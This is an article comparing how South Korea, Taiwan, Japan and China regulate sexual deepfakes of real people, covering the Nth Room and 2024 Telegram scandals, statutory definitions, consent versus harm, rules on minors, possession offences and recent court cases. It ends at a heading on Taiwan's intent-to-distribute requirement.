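# Laws against sexual deepfakes of real people in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China

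## How sexual deepfakes became a legal problem in East Asia

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image, video or audio clip that is made or altered by artificial intelligence and depicts a real person without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning behind the first such tools. East Asian governments have responded very differently. South Korea punishes people who make, keep or watch sexual deepfakes, as well as those who spread them. Taiwan added a new crime to its Criminal Code in 2023. China applies many of its rules to companies that offer AI tools, and Japan has relied largely on old laws against obscenity and defamation.

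Those old laws fit deepfakes badly. A ban on covert filming covers pointing a camera at a real body, which making a deepfake doesn't require. According to Cho and Song, in *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns*, the only charges available in South Korea before 2020 were defamation and distributing obscene material, and both had strict conditions. Obscenity law is also awkward for victims to rely on because it protects public morals, so it makes no difference whether the person pictured consented. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a 1997 case in which high-school students filmed their assault on a middle-school girl. The authorities arrested the girl too, and she received probation for creating obscene material.

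### From hand editing to chatbots

People were faking sexual pictures of real people before generative AI. By the mid-2010s South Koreans had a phrase for it, *jiin neungyok*, roughly "humiliating an acquaintance". 백 and 박 (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for the women's and family foundation of Gyeonggi province, object that the phrase reflects the perpetrator's point of view. Perpetrators took photographs from women's social media accounts, altered them by hand in editing programs, and posted them with the women's names and their schools or workplaces. Early face-swapping software automated part of the work but still required some skill.

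That barrier fell in the early 2020s with undressing services, which are apps, bots or websites used mainly to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Cha and colleagues describe bots on the messaging app Telegram that produced an image within seconds. New users got a few images free, and after that each could cost as little as 2,000 won (less than two US dollars). Customers could easily start making the images themselves. In a 2021 case, a middle-school student paid a stranger online for a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls, then learned the technique, made 177 images himself and sold them through Telegram.

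By January 2026, people were using Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children, which they shared on the social network X. This alarmed regulators in China and elsewhere, according to Caixin Global's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026).

Grok is a hosted model. It runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can restrict what it produces or block a user. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer no longer has that control. This difference greatly affects what a law can achieve. In October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 31-year-old company employee from Akita, in northern Japan, who had no professional training in AI. The Star's *Japan grapples with deepfake pornography, with laws yet to catch up* reports that police suspect he used free software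 on his home computer to create 20,000 sexual images from pictures of 262 people, including actresses, pop idols and announcers.

### Where a law can act

A law against sexual deepfakes can target any of five parties: the maker, who produces or commissions the image; the holder or viewer, who keeps or watches it; the distributor, who posts, sends or sells it; the tool provider, who supplies the app, bot or model; and the platform, which carries the image to other people. Downstream use is what makers, holders and distributors do with a model or its output. A provider duty is a legal obligation on the company that offers the AI service.

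The same person often makes, shares and views a sexual deepfake, and the hard cases arise when he does only one or two of these, such as a student who makes an image of a classmate and shows it to nobody. Until the autumn of 2024, South Korean law made creating such an image a crime only if the maker meant others to see it, according to a CBS News report on the National Assembly's vote to extend the law. That September, some 6,000 women had rallied in Seoul, chanting "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike". The chant did not mention the companies behind the tools and the chat rooms.

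Liability also takes different forms, which determine who has to act and what they have to prove. Under criminal law, the state prosecutes, and a court can impose prison or a fine. The prosecution has to meet a high standard of proof and often has to prove what the suspect intended.

Under administrative liability, a regulator or another public authority can issue an order, fine a company or take a product off the market without a criminal trial. Taiwan's rules of 2023 let officials fine internet companies between NT$60,000 and NT$600,000 (about US$2,000 to US$20,000) if they have no mechanism for immediately removing illegal sexual images. In September 2025 China's internet regulator publicised the case of a company in Zhejiang province whose deepfake app was taken off the app stores after it failed a security assessment. A regulator acting on that ground does not have to find a victim or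 a particular image.

In a civil case, the victim sues the wrongdoer, usually for compensation or for an order to take the material down. The victim generally has to identify someone to sue and pay for the case. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly that compares laws around the world, notes that several countries have added civil remedies to their criminal offences. In April 2026, Japan's justice ministry convened a panel on civil liability for the unauthorised use of people's likenesses and voices. The panel's draft guidelines treat a person's voice as legally protected (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *Japan ministry panel says voices 'legally protected' from AI-assisted misuse*, 2026). A prosecutor can pursue the maker of an image while a regulator fines the website and the victim claims damages.

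### The Nth Room and the first Korean law

The first of the scandals mainly involved sexual material obtained through blackmail, rather than deepfakes. Between 2018 and 2020, men ran a network of Telegram chat rooms in South Korea that the press called the "Nth Room". Its first operator looked for girls and young women who had posted revealing pictures on anonymous social media accounts. He found out who they were by hacking and posing as the police, then threatened to expose them unless they sent him further, more violent sexual material. The operators used free rooms to advertise paid ones. Two university students, working as an investigative team called Team Flame, uncovered the rooms in July 2019, and large news outlets picked up the story late that year. In November 2020, a court sentenced the operator of an offshoot, the "Doctor's Room", to 40 years in prison.

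Most of the images in these rooms were real ones that the operators had extorted, but one of the first legislative results was a deepfake crime. In January 2020 a petition to the National Assembly for tougher policing and sentencing of digital sex crimes gathered 100,000 signatures. Legislators declined to send it to a full vote, saying a pending amendment already reflected its purpose. Campaigners complained that the amendment dealt only with making and distributing deepfakes. The amendment created the false video offence, Article 14-2 of South Korea's special act on sexual crimes, which took effect on 25 June 2020.

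A broader package of bills followed in late April. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that it became a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual images captured without consent, with up to three years in prison. Because the bills covered only filmed images, watching a deepfake of an adult remained legal in South Korea for the next four years.

### Taiwan, 2021 to 2023

In October 2021 police in Taiwan arrested a YouTuber on suspicion of making and selling deepfake pornographic videos of more than 100 public figures, including well-known politicians. The justice ministry published a draft law the following month. It had begun work on "revenge porn", the sharing of genuine intimate recordings without consent, in March, the minister told the Taipei Times, but it wrote the deepfake provisions because the legislature demanded them. The cabinet approved the drafts in March 2022. The legislature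 passed the Criminal Code amendments on 7 January 2023 and changes to two other acts, on sexual assault and on the sexual exploitation of children, on 10 January. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes amendments to curb sexual assault video, child pornography* (2023) cites both the YouTuber's arrest and the Nth Room case, which also shaped South Korean law, as causes of the reform.

### South Korea's school and university channels, 2024

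In May 2024 South Korean media reported that a Seoul National University graduate in his 40s had allegedly worked with three other men to make sexual deepfakes and share them on Telegram. Investigators had identified 61 victims by September, 12 of them alumni of the same university, according to The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024).

Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the wider scandal to 19 August, when a run of cases at universities began to come to light. Fortune (2024) reported that one Telegram group had 1,200 members, who exchanged addresses and student IDs along with the images. Journalists then found rooms organised by region, university and school. According to Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads*, a member would post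 a woman's personal details to find others who knew her. The newspaper counted about 20,000 members across the regional and university rooms, but warned that the true scale was hard to estimate because most rooms had closed once the press reported on them.

A much larger number, 220,000, was also reported worldwide. It is the number of subscribers to a single channel that produced deepfakes on demand, not the number of people who had made images. Other information came from anonymous users. Logically Facts, a fact-checking outlet, traced a post on X of 24 August that had more than 18 million views by early September, and a "deepfake map" that another user circulated two days later. The education ministry, cited by 백 and 박, counted 617 victims in schools between January and 6 September 2024, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers.

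The government moved within days. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation on 27 August, and police began a seven-month crackdown the next day. Seoul police also opened an inquiry into Telegram for abetting the crimes. A senior officer told DW that the company had not responded to requests for account information in earlier cases. On 26 September the National Assembly passed the amendments that extended the false video offence to people who possess or watch deepfakes, and on 14 November it passed further measures. 백 and 박 write that the declaration of martial law that December, the impeachment and the change of government soon drew public attention away from the subject.

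### Classmates in Japan, face-swaps in China

Japan had no single scandal of this kind. Its police received more than 100 reports in 2024 about sexual deepfakes of minors made from photographs of school events and graduation yearbooks. Most of the victims were at junior high or high school, and several at elementary school. The number of cases involving children more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026). The Star reported in October 2025 that Japan still had no law directly regulating deepfake pornography, and that a government working group had decided to strengthen policing, encourage removal requests, and produce a national plan by the end of the next fiscal year. Kazuna Kanajiri, who heads a Japanese organisation for victims of digital sex crimes, gave one reason for the slow response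 in New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea*. She argued that society finds it hard to see a deepfake as a violation of anyone's rights because Japanese law tolerates fictional sexual depictions of children.

In China, sexual deepfakes are part of a larger face-swapping trade that includes fraud, blackmail and fake celebrity advertisements. Caixin Global cites a survey by the Internet Society of China in which more than 40% of respondents said they had been harassed with deepfake pornography. That figure may include people who received such material as well as people depicted in it. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed more than 380,000 videos in 2025 for breaking its rules on obscene content, though that total is not limited to deepfakes.

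### Victims and suspects

South Korea's national support centre helped 1,807 people with deepfakes and similar altered images in 2024, and 97% of them were women or girls. Teenagers and younger children made up 46%, and people in their twenties another 46%. Women's groups complained to New Lines Magazine that public anger centred on schoolgirls and overlooked adult women. The figures support this complaint, since about as many of the victims were adult women, but they include only people who discovered the images and asked the centre for help.

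Entertainers are the other large group of victims. A US security firm counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023 and classed 98% of them as pornography. It reported that 53% of the people depicted in deepfake pornography were South Korean, 10% Japanese, 3% Chinese and 2% Taiwanese. Such a count is far more likely to include deepfakes of celebrities on public websites than those of classmates in closed chat rooms, so it is a poor measure of how common the school cases are.

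Suspects in the school cases tend to be teenage boys who know the victim. Teenage boys made up 83% of the people South Korean police arrested for sexual deepfakes in 2024, according to New Lines Magazine. Observers cited by Courthouse News say the boys' motives are pranks, curiosity or misogyny. Suspects who target celebrities are more often adult men selling the deepfakes. The Akita suspect offered subscriptions at five prices and, police believe, took in about 1.2 million yen (roughly US$8,000).

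### The main instruments

Each jurisdiction relies mainly on the legal instruments below. Article 14-2 of the Korean act now covers much more than distribution, but the official English edition from South Korea's Ministry of Justice (2024) still gives it the heading "Distribution of False Video Products". Taiwan's false sexual image offence is in Article 319-4 of its Criminal Code. Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, and the Chinese rules cover all such services, sexual or not.

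| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | False video offence, Article 14-2 of the special act on sexual crimes | Promulgated 24 March 2020, in force 25 June 2020; major amendment promulgated 16 October 2024 |
| Taiwan | False sexual image offence, Article 319-4 of the Criminal Code | Passed 7 January 2023 |
| China | Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services | In force 10 January 2023 |
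| Japan | No dedicated offence as of October 2025; Penal Code provisions on obscenity and defamation | Penal Code enacted 1907 |

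## Which images the laws cover

South Korea and Taiwan define fake sexual images in their criminal law. In Japan and China, which have no such definition, police, courts and victims have to deal with sexual deepfakes under rules written for pornography, genuine intimate photographs or the protection of a person's portrait. The table compares these rules and gives the interest each one protects, which largely determines what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove.

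| Rule | Material covered | Interest protected | Main point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: false video offence, Article 14-2 | A photo, video or sound recording of a person's face, body or voice, altered into a form that may arouse sexual desire or shame | Sexual autonomy | The alteration was against the person's will |
| Taiwan: false sexual image offence, Article 319-4 | A "false" sexual image of another person, made by computer synthesis or other technology | Privacy and personality rights, according to the drafters | The image could harm the person |
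| Japan: obscenity offence, Penal Code Article 175 | Obscene documents, pictures, recordings and data | Public morals | The material is obscene |
| Japan: "revenge porn" act of 2014 | An image for which someone photographed a person in a sexual state, in private | Honour and an undisturbed private life | Third parties can identify the person photographed |
| China: obscenity offences, Criminal Law Articles 363 to 367 | Articles that depict sexual acts in detail or openly promote pornography | Public morals | The material is obscene, and the spreader sought profit or caused serious effects |
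| China: Civil Code rights in portrait, voice and reputation | A likeness or voice by which others can recognise a person | The person's portrait, voice and reputation | The person is recognisable and did not consent |

### Consent in South Korea, harm in Taiwan

South Korea's Article 14-2 applies to anyone who edits, synthesises or processes a recording of another person's face, body or voice into a form that may arouse sexual desire or shame, against that person's will. The prosecution must prove that the subject is a real person who did not agree. The wording does not require the result to look genuine or anyone to have believed it. Whether an image "may arouse sexual desire or shame" is judged objectively. In the related offence of covert filming, which uses nearly the same phrase, judges take the standpoint of an average person of the victim's sex and age.

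The act's stated purpose is to protect the life and bodily safety of victims of sexual violence and to help establish a healthy social order. Because the crime depends on a lack of consent, lawyers usually describe the interest it protects as sexual autonomy, a person's right to decide about their own sexual life. The act still reflects some concern for public morals, since it also classes the Criminal Act's much older offences of making and distributing obscene pictures as sexual violence crimes.

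Two articles of Taiwan's Criminal Code set out which images are covered. Article 10 defines a "sexual image" as an image or electromagnetic record of sexual intercourse, or of private parts or sex-related acts that could "objectively arouse sexual desire or shame" (Ministry of Justice, *Criminal Code of the Republic of China*, official English text, 2023). Article 319-4 applies to anyone who uses computer synthesis or similar methods to make such an image of someone else, intending to let others see it, and to anyone who shows it to others. The image must also be "able to cause harm" to the victim, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that it did.

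Taiwan's Article 319-4 does not mention consent, although the neighbouring articles on secret recordings and on sharing genuine intimate images both do. Consent presumably still matters under the harm requirement, since it is hard to see how an image could harm a person who agreed to it. But at trial, a Taiwanese prosecutor has to argue about what the image could do to the victim, whereas a Korean prosecutor asks her whether she agreed.

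South Korean and Taiwanese law also differ on sound. The Korean offence covers faked sexual voice recordings. In Taiwan, when two legislators asked why the bill left voices out, a justice ministry official replied that sound did less damage than pictures. Shih (2025), in *The Regulation of Deepfake Sexual Images in Taiwan's Criminal Law*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, recounts the exchange and agrees with the official, arguing that people trust their eyes more than their ears. That may be true of strangers, but it is less obviously true of friends or colleagues who know the voice well.

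The words "sexual desire or shame" have drawn criticism in Taiwan because they come from a constitutional ruling on obscenity. The legal scholar Lin Wan-shan, whose argument Shih adopts, points out that an image can violate someone's sexual privacy without being obscene. A definition based on obscenity is therefore a poor way to identify the images that injure people.

### Obscenity and "revenge porn" in Japan

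Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code punishes people who distribute or publicly display obscene material, but the code does not define "obscene". Under the Supreme Court's test, best known from its 1957 judgment on a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, material is obscene if it needlessly excites sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and runs against good sexual morals. The test does not depend on who is shown, so a prosecutor can win without identifying the person in the picture.

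Japanese publishers pixelate genitals because the police have long, in practice, drawn the line for obscenity at uncovered genitals. The Penal Code contains no such rule, and judges assess the work as a whole. In 2007 the Supreme Court let stand a comics publisher's conviction even though shading partly covered the drawings. Pixelation therefore makes prosecution unlikely but still possible. It helps a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake very little, because her classmates or colleagues still recognise her. It also means the police probably can't use the obscenity charge.

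The 2014 act against "revenge porn" protects individuals, but it covers only images made by photographing a person in a sexual state. It excludes those where the person freely agreed to the photograph knowing that outsiders would see it. The offence is publishing the image in a way that lets third parties identify "the person photographed". In a typical sexual deepfake, the body belongs to an unknown performer or to nobody. Viewers can identify the woman whose face appears, but she isn't the person photographed, because she was never in front of a camera in that state.

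The remaining option is defamation. To use it, a prosecutor has to treat the image as a factual claim that the victim took part in the scene, and show that this claim damages her reputation. The charge suits a video that its maker passes off as a leaked recording much better than one openly labelled as a fake.

### Obscene articles and personal rights in China

Chinese criminal law is also based on protecting public morals. Article 367 of the Criminal Law defines obscene articles as books, films, recordings, pictures and other items that depict sexual acts in detail or openly promote pornography, with exceptions for medical and scientific works and for art of real value. As in Japan, prosecutors do not need a victim or proof that she refused consent, but they must show that the image is obscene. A face-swapped picture that is humiliating but only suggestive may therefore fall outside the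 offence.

Civil law gives individuals in China more options. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a portrait as any external image by which others can recognise a person, and expressly forbids infringing someone's portrait by using information technology to forge it. Claimants no longer have to show that the wrongdoer was seeking profit, as they did before the code. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 adds another claim, because it treats facial data as sensitive information that others may generally handle only with specific consent. However, it exempts individuals who process data for personal or household affairs, so it is easier to use against an app company than against a student making images at home.

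Because China has no dedicated AI law, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on 7 September 2026 on how judges should apply existing statutes to AI disputes. Under Article 4, according to 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a summary by the state broadcaster, a person infringes another's rights in name and portrait by using AI to process them without consent, generating a digital likeness that identifies the person, and using or publishing it. Anyone who lowers the person's standing by making the likeness behave improperly also infringes the right to reputation. The claimant has to prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise.

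The Chinese wording is slightly narrower than some English accounts. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that people may not "create or distribute" recognisable replicas without consent. In the Chinese text, infringement requires both generating the likeness and using or publishing it, so someone who makes a picture but never uses or publishes it is not clearly liable under this article. The opinion does extend to sexual images, since Xinhua gives the example of a person who can ask a court for an injunction after others have used their altered face to spread false sexual claims.

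The judges put privacy in a separate rule, which covers people who use AI to extract private facts from someone's public accounts, or to film or eavesdrop on private activities. A fake sexual image doesn't reveal such facts, and the opinion places fake likenesses under portrait and reputation rights.

### Can a fake invade privacy?

In Taiwan, by contrast, the government's explanatory notes to Article 319-4 name privacy and personality rights as the protected interests, a choice that is still disputed. The Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts and submitted the bill jointly with the justice ministry, attached a comment disagreeing. It argued that privacy protects real information about a person's private life, while a deepfake attaches the victim's face to someone else's body, so it reveals nothing private about her and injures her reputation instead. Most Taiwanese scholars also reject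 privacy as the basis of the offence, though they disagree about what should replace it.

The legislature never settled the matter. In *Criminal Regulation of Deepfake*, another thesis from National Taiwan University, Chin (2023) quotes a justice ministry official who told legislators that scholars and courts would have to work out whether the article also protected reputation. Legislators had more than 20 competing drafts to consider. According to the official record cited by Shih, the chair of the final cross-party talks asked for comments on Article 319-4, heard none and adopted the government's version.

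Shih defends the drafters' choice over the alternative of treating the offense as damage to reputation. To convict someone of damaging a woman's reputation, Shih argues, a court has to accept that people think less of a woman who appears in a sexual image, and its judgment then lends official support to that prejudice. The reputation theory would also make the new article redundant, because Taiwan already had a crime of aggravated defamation.

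His positive argument relies on a broader idea of privacy, which covers both keeping secrets and controlling one's own intimate sphere, including how one presents it to others. Someone who circulates a sexual deepfake in effect speaks for the victim about her sexual life. Other scholars whom Shih cites add that the victim can often rebut the image only by disclosing true facts about her private life, so she loses real privacy as well.

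Chin rejects both sides. He would limit privacy to protection against prying into secrets and disclosing them, because Taiwanese constitutional law already protects other personal interests under separate headings. He agrees that the reputation theory carries a stigma, and instead proposes an "image interest" in not having others present a false version of oneself, whether or not it lowers anyone's opinion. Shih replies that this interest keeps turning back into an interest in reputation, as he thinks it has in German case law. For example, a fake that flatters its subject by conventional standards of beauty may not harm her image, but it still takes away her control over her intimate life.

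The dispute has at least one practical consequence, which favours the privacy theory. As fakes improve, some people will share a genuine intimate recording believing it is a deepfake, or the reverse. If the two offences protect different interests and exclude each other, a defendant who made that mistake may be convicted of neither. If both protect privacy, Shih argues, judges can read one offence as containing the other and convict.

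The critics agree more about the word "false". The Chinese text of Article 319-4 refers to a sexual image that is "untrue", a term the official English version replaces with "synthetic". The scholar Hsu Heng-da, whose work Chin reviews, argued before the law passed that it should refer to "simulated" or "lifelike" images, and Shih proposes much the same. Deepfakes differ from older lies about people in how real they look, but a crude collage is as untrue as a convincing video. Combined with the phrase "computer synthesis or other technological methods", the present wording covers pictures pasted together in a basic drawing program. Chin would exclude any fake that a reasonable person could not mistake for a real image, since in his view it harms no protected interest.

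However, the legislators probably chose broad words so that the article would outlast any one technique, as Shih himself acknowledges. Another scholar would leave the text alone and have judges limit it to images about as realistic as deepfakes. A realism requirement could exclude the hand-edited pictures that circulated in South Korea before generative AI, which could humiliate their targets whether or not anyone took them for photographs. Every case would also include an argument over how realistic the fake was.

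### When no one can identify the person

Consent, privacy and reputation belong to real people, so a prosecution can fail if it cannot show that an image depicts one. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) describes such a case from a district court in Goyang, near Seoul, which came to light in 2025. Prosecutors charged a man with distributing sexual deepfakes after he posted AI-generated pictures of naked women to a Telegram chat. His lawyer argued that the women did not exist, and the court acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that any of them was real.

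Doubt about whether the women were real was enough for the judges to accept the defence, because the false video offence requires a real person whose will the image violated. Anyone who passes on images from unknown sources can raise the same defence, and it gets stronger as image models get better at generating realistic people who do not exist. It fails if a woman comes forward and recognises herself, but she may never learn of a picture shared in a closed chat room.

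A bill from Huh Young and nine other members of South Korea's ruling Democratic Party would cover sexually explicit material that has no real victim but shows a fictional person or representation whom viewers could mistake for a real individual. Making or distributing it would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about US$36,000). Possessing, buying, storing or watching it would carry up to three years or 30 million won. These are the same maximums as for images of real adults. By August 2026 the bill had reached a subcommittee of the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

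The bill would make prosecutions like the one in Goyang much easier, but it would also change the offence's purpose. Sexual images of people who don't exist violate nobody's consent. The sponsors justify the bill by pointing to content that causes "sexual humiliation or disgust", which is close to the reasoning behind an obscenity offence. Korean obscenity law already covers distributing such images, so the bill would mainly extend the law to people who make or keep them in private. The equal penalties are hard to defend on grounds of sexual autonomy, since a man who makes a sexual image of an imaginary woman would face the same maximum as one who makes an image of a colleague. A narrower bill could have kept the requirement that the image show a real person and made that easier to prove.

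The Chinese opinion, for example, frames that proof as recognisability. A claimant must show that the output identifies her and that someone used AI to process her name, portrait or similar attributes. A name alone could be enough, so a picture generated from a written request might qualify even if nobody uploaded a photograph. A similar rule for voices requires that the infringer used the person's voice as training material and produced a recognisable imitation of it. The Beijing Internet Court had already protected an identifiable voice in April 2024, in China's first case on AI-generated voices.

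A deepfake often combines parts of two real people, and a test of recognisability tends to protect the one whose face is visible. In 2024 the same Beijing court heard a claim from a woman whose videos a face-swapping app had used as templates, letting customers put their own faces over hers. The court held that the app had not infringed her portrait rights, because the features that identified her were gone, but that it had handled her personal information without consent. A performer whose body appears under someone else's face would have the same difficulty.

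Taiwan's Criminal Code does not expressly require that the person shown be identifiable. Lin contrasts its Article 10 with Japan's 2014 act, under which third parties must be able to identify the person photographed. Shih wants Taiwan to add a similar requirement and use it to decide who the victim is. The person whose face is shown and the person whose body is shown would each count as a victim if the image can be linked to them.

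### Stricter rules for minors

Separate laws cover sexual images of children. Consent is irrelevant under these laws, and they often apply to people who never meant to share anything. Taiwan's act against the sexual exploitation of children and youths protects everyone under 18. It is broader than Article 319-4 because it covers sexual drawings and voice recordings as well as sexual images. Making such material carries one to seven years in prison, and possessing it without a legitimate reason is also an offence.

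China has no separate crime of child pornography. Its law on the protection of minors bans making, spreading or possessing obscene material about them, but possession alone is not a crime under the Criminal Law. Age matters mainly to the obscenity offences. A 2010 judicial interpretation halves the quantity of material that triggers prosecution where the content involves children under 14.

South Korea has the harshest penalties. Under its act on the protection of children and youths, anyone who produces sexual exploitation material faces at least five years in prison or a life sentence. The material must show either a child or youth (someone under 19) or "a person or representation" clearly recognisable as one, engaged in sexual conduct. South Korea's Supreme Court, 대법원 (2025), decided on 14 August 2025 which of these two categories covers a deepfake of a real child.

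The judges held that the first branch requires an actual child to take part. When someone combines a real child's face with another person's body, the result is an image of an invented child, and no child "appears" in it. Such an image can still fall under the second branch if it depicts sexual conduct by a child and the figure is clearly recognisable as one. Judges have to consider together the figure's appearance and physical development, the real person's age and identity, and the image's source and setting.

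The defendant in that case had altered photographs of a minor. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that the pictures did not qualify as exploitation material, dismissed the prosecutors' appeal and left in place a conviction for the false video offence. Producing exploitation material carries a minimum sentence of five years, which was the basic maximum for the false video offence until October 2024. Under the ruling, the stricter act may not cover a real schoolgirl's face on an adult body, even though it may cover an image of a wholly imaginary child who is clearly recognisable as a child.

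Japan's law against child prostitution and child pornography protects only real children under 18, not drawn or invented ones. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in 2020, when it upheld a man's conviction over computer graphics he had based on photographs of a real girl. To bring a case under this law, prosecutors therefore have to trace an AI image back to a real child.

On 4 June 2026 the Nagoya District Court ruled that AI-generated naked images based on photographs of real pupils were child pornography. It was the first time a Japanese court had applied the child pornography law to the possession of AI-generated sexual deepfakes. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes the defendant as a 35-year-old former elementary school teacher, one of seven teachers believed to have shared secretly filmed images of girls on social media. The judge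 found that the AI images came from an image-editing website and were based on photographs of pupils that had been sent to another member of the group.

Unlike prosecutors in Goyang, those in Nagoya could trace the finished pictures to photographs of real people. The police knew of a circle of teachers with access to particular pupils, and such tracing will be possible less often where images circulate among strangers. The court sentenced the man to three and a half years in prison, while prosecutors had requested six. The sentence also covered other acts, which probably account for most of it, since possessing child pornography out of sexual interest carries at most one year in Japan.

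## Making, keeping and viewing an image without sharing it

The Nagoya teacher's sentence covered, among other acts, keeping sexual images of children, which is a crime in itself in Japan. Merely keeping a sexual deepfake of an adult is not a crime in Japan, Taiwan or China. It has been a crime in South Korea since 16 October 2024, when the country also began to punish people who watch such images or make them only for themselves.

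### How South Korea dropped the purpose of distribution

South Korea's false video offence originally punished makers only if they acted for the purpose of distribution. Under the Korean act, distribution includes selling, lending, handing over and publicly showing an image, as well as posting it. The maximum sentence was five years in prison, or seven if the maker wanted to make money, according to Cho in *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*. The article did not cover people who made images only for themselves, or people who bought or watched images made by others.

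백 and 박 summarise Han Min-kyung's study of 124 first-instance judgments involving 129 defendants. Convictions depended on whether the prosecution could show a purpose of distribution, which judges interpreted strictly. The study probably understates the effect of this requirement, since it could not count cases that police or prosecutors dropped because they had found images but no sign that the suspect meant to send them to anyone.

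| Conduct | Article 14-2 before 16 October 2024 | Article 14-2 since then |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image in order to distribute it | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Making an image with no proven purpose of distribution | No offence | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing an image | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |

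Making an image for oneself now carries the same maximum penalty as distributing it or secretly filming a real person. Very little editing is enough to commit the offence. The Korean law article *성폭력처벌법 제14조의2 허위영상물에 해당하지 않는 딥페이크(Deepfake) 음란물에 대한 형사법적 대응 방안* argues that cases will therefore depend mainly on whether the result is in a form likely to arouse sexual desire or shame.

### The word "knowingly"

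On 25 September 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee of South Korea's National Assembly added the word "knowingly" to the clause on possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes, to protect people who do not know what they have or are watching, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). For example, a messaging app may automatically save every picture in a group chat, or a viewer may believe that a video shows a consenting performer.

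The word stayed in the bill for one day. Critics objected that it clashed with existing law and legal terminology, and the opposition moved an amendment to delete it before the final vote on 26 September. The Assembly then passed the bill by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. Some English-language coverage omitted the change. For example, *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (Jung, 2024) describes the law as passed with the protective clause still in it.

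The law probably does not punish people who do not know that a video is a deepfake, although the Asia Business Daily concluded that it now can. Article 13 of the Korean Criminal Act exempts people who were unaware of the facts that make up an offence unless a statute provides otherwise, and Article 14-2 does not provide otherwise. The prosecution still has to show that the viewer knew the video was a deepfake, or at least accepted that it might be. The 2020 clause on possessing secretly filmed images does not explicitly require knowledge either.

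Legislators had a precedent for punishing possession. The version of the law on images of minors in force before June 2020 expressly punished people who knowingly possessed such material (대법원, *2021도4265*, 2023).

Another ruling on images of minors may affect people who saved deepfakes before the reform. The defendant in *2022도15319* (2023) had copied the material in May 2019 and kept it until August 2020. The Supreme Court (대법원) treated possession as a single continuing offence and applied the law in force when the possession ended. If judges read Article 14-2 in the same way, someone who downloaded a deepfake in 2023 and still had it after 16 October 2024 has committed the new crime.

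### The Seoul laboratory case

Between November 2025 and May 2026, a Chinese doctoral student in Seoul used AI to make 1,141 sexual pictures and videos with the faces of seven women from his research laboratory. In September 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced the 30-year-old to 18 months in prison, 40 hours of treatment and a five-year ban on working at institutions for children, teenagers or disabled people (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*). Prosecutors had asked for three years in prison.

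The court found no evidence that he had distributed anything and counted this in his favour, along with his confession, remorse and clean record. Some Chinese reports give his crime as habitually editing "and distributing" false videos, but that is only the offence's official name. The court convicted him of making the images habitually, which raises the maximum sentence by up to half, to ten and a half years.

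Both sides appealed the sentence. At the hearing on 17 November, the prosecution again asked for three years and asked the court to confiscate the defendant's laptop and phone. The defence said that the computer had automatically saved the files as temporary files and that nothing showed he had meant to share them. His lawyer added that he had lost his doctorate, had spent more than 150 days in custody and might face deportation (郝 2026, *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半*). The appeal judgment is due on 15 December 2026.

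He had also deposited 7 million won (about US$5,200) with the court for each woman, and all seven refused the money. Such deposits were controversial because some defendants made them shortly before judgment, hoping for a lighter sentence, regardless of what the victim wanted. An amendment to South Korea's Criminal Procedure Act, promulgated on the same day as the deepfake reform, therefore requires judges to hear the victim's opinion before sentencing, but it does not bar them from giving the deposit some weight.

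The day before the hearing, a Chinese campaign group called Ray In (如荧) filed a petition asking for a severe sentence. *我们把中国女性的严惩请愿递进韩国深伪性影像案卷* (Bamboo, 2026), an essay by the member who attended, describes the 13-minute hearing. The presiding judge listed the defendant's own letters, then mentioned the petition and checked with the prosecutor that it came from a women's group that did not represent the victims. The victims' lawyer then cited the petition in asking for the heaviest sentence the law allows. He also asked whether a foreign group with no direct connection to a case had ever filed such a petition before, and the judge agreed that it was surprising.

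Bamboo had wondered whether some of the victims were Chinese, but the victims' lawyer said all seven were Korean. The case mattered to the group mainly because of Chinese law. Bamboo says it is extremely rare for a Chinese man to be tried only for making such images, and it wants China to make this a separate crime.

### Taiwan's intent-to-distribute requirement

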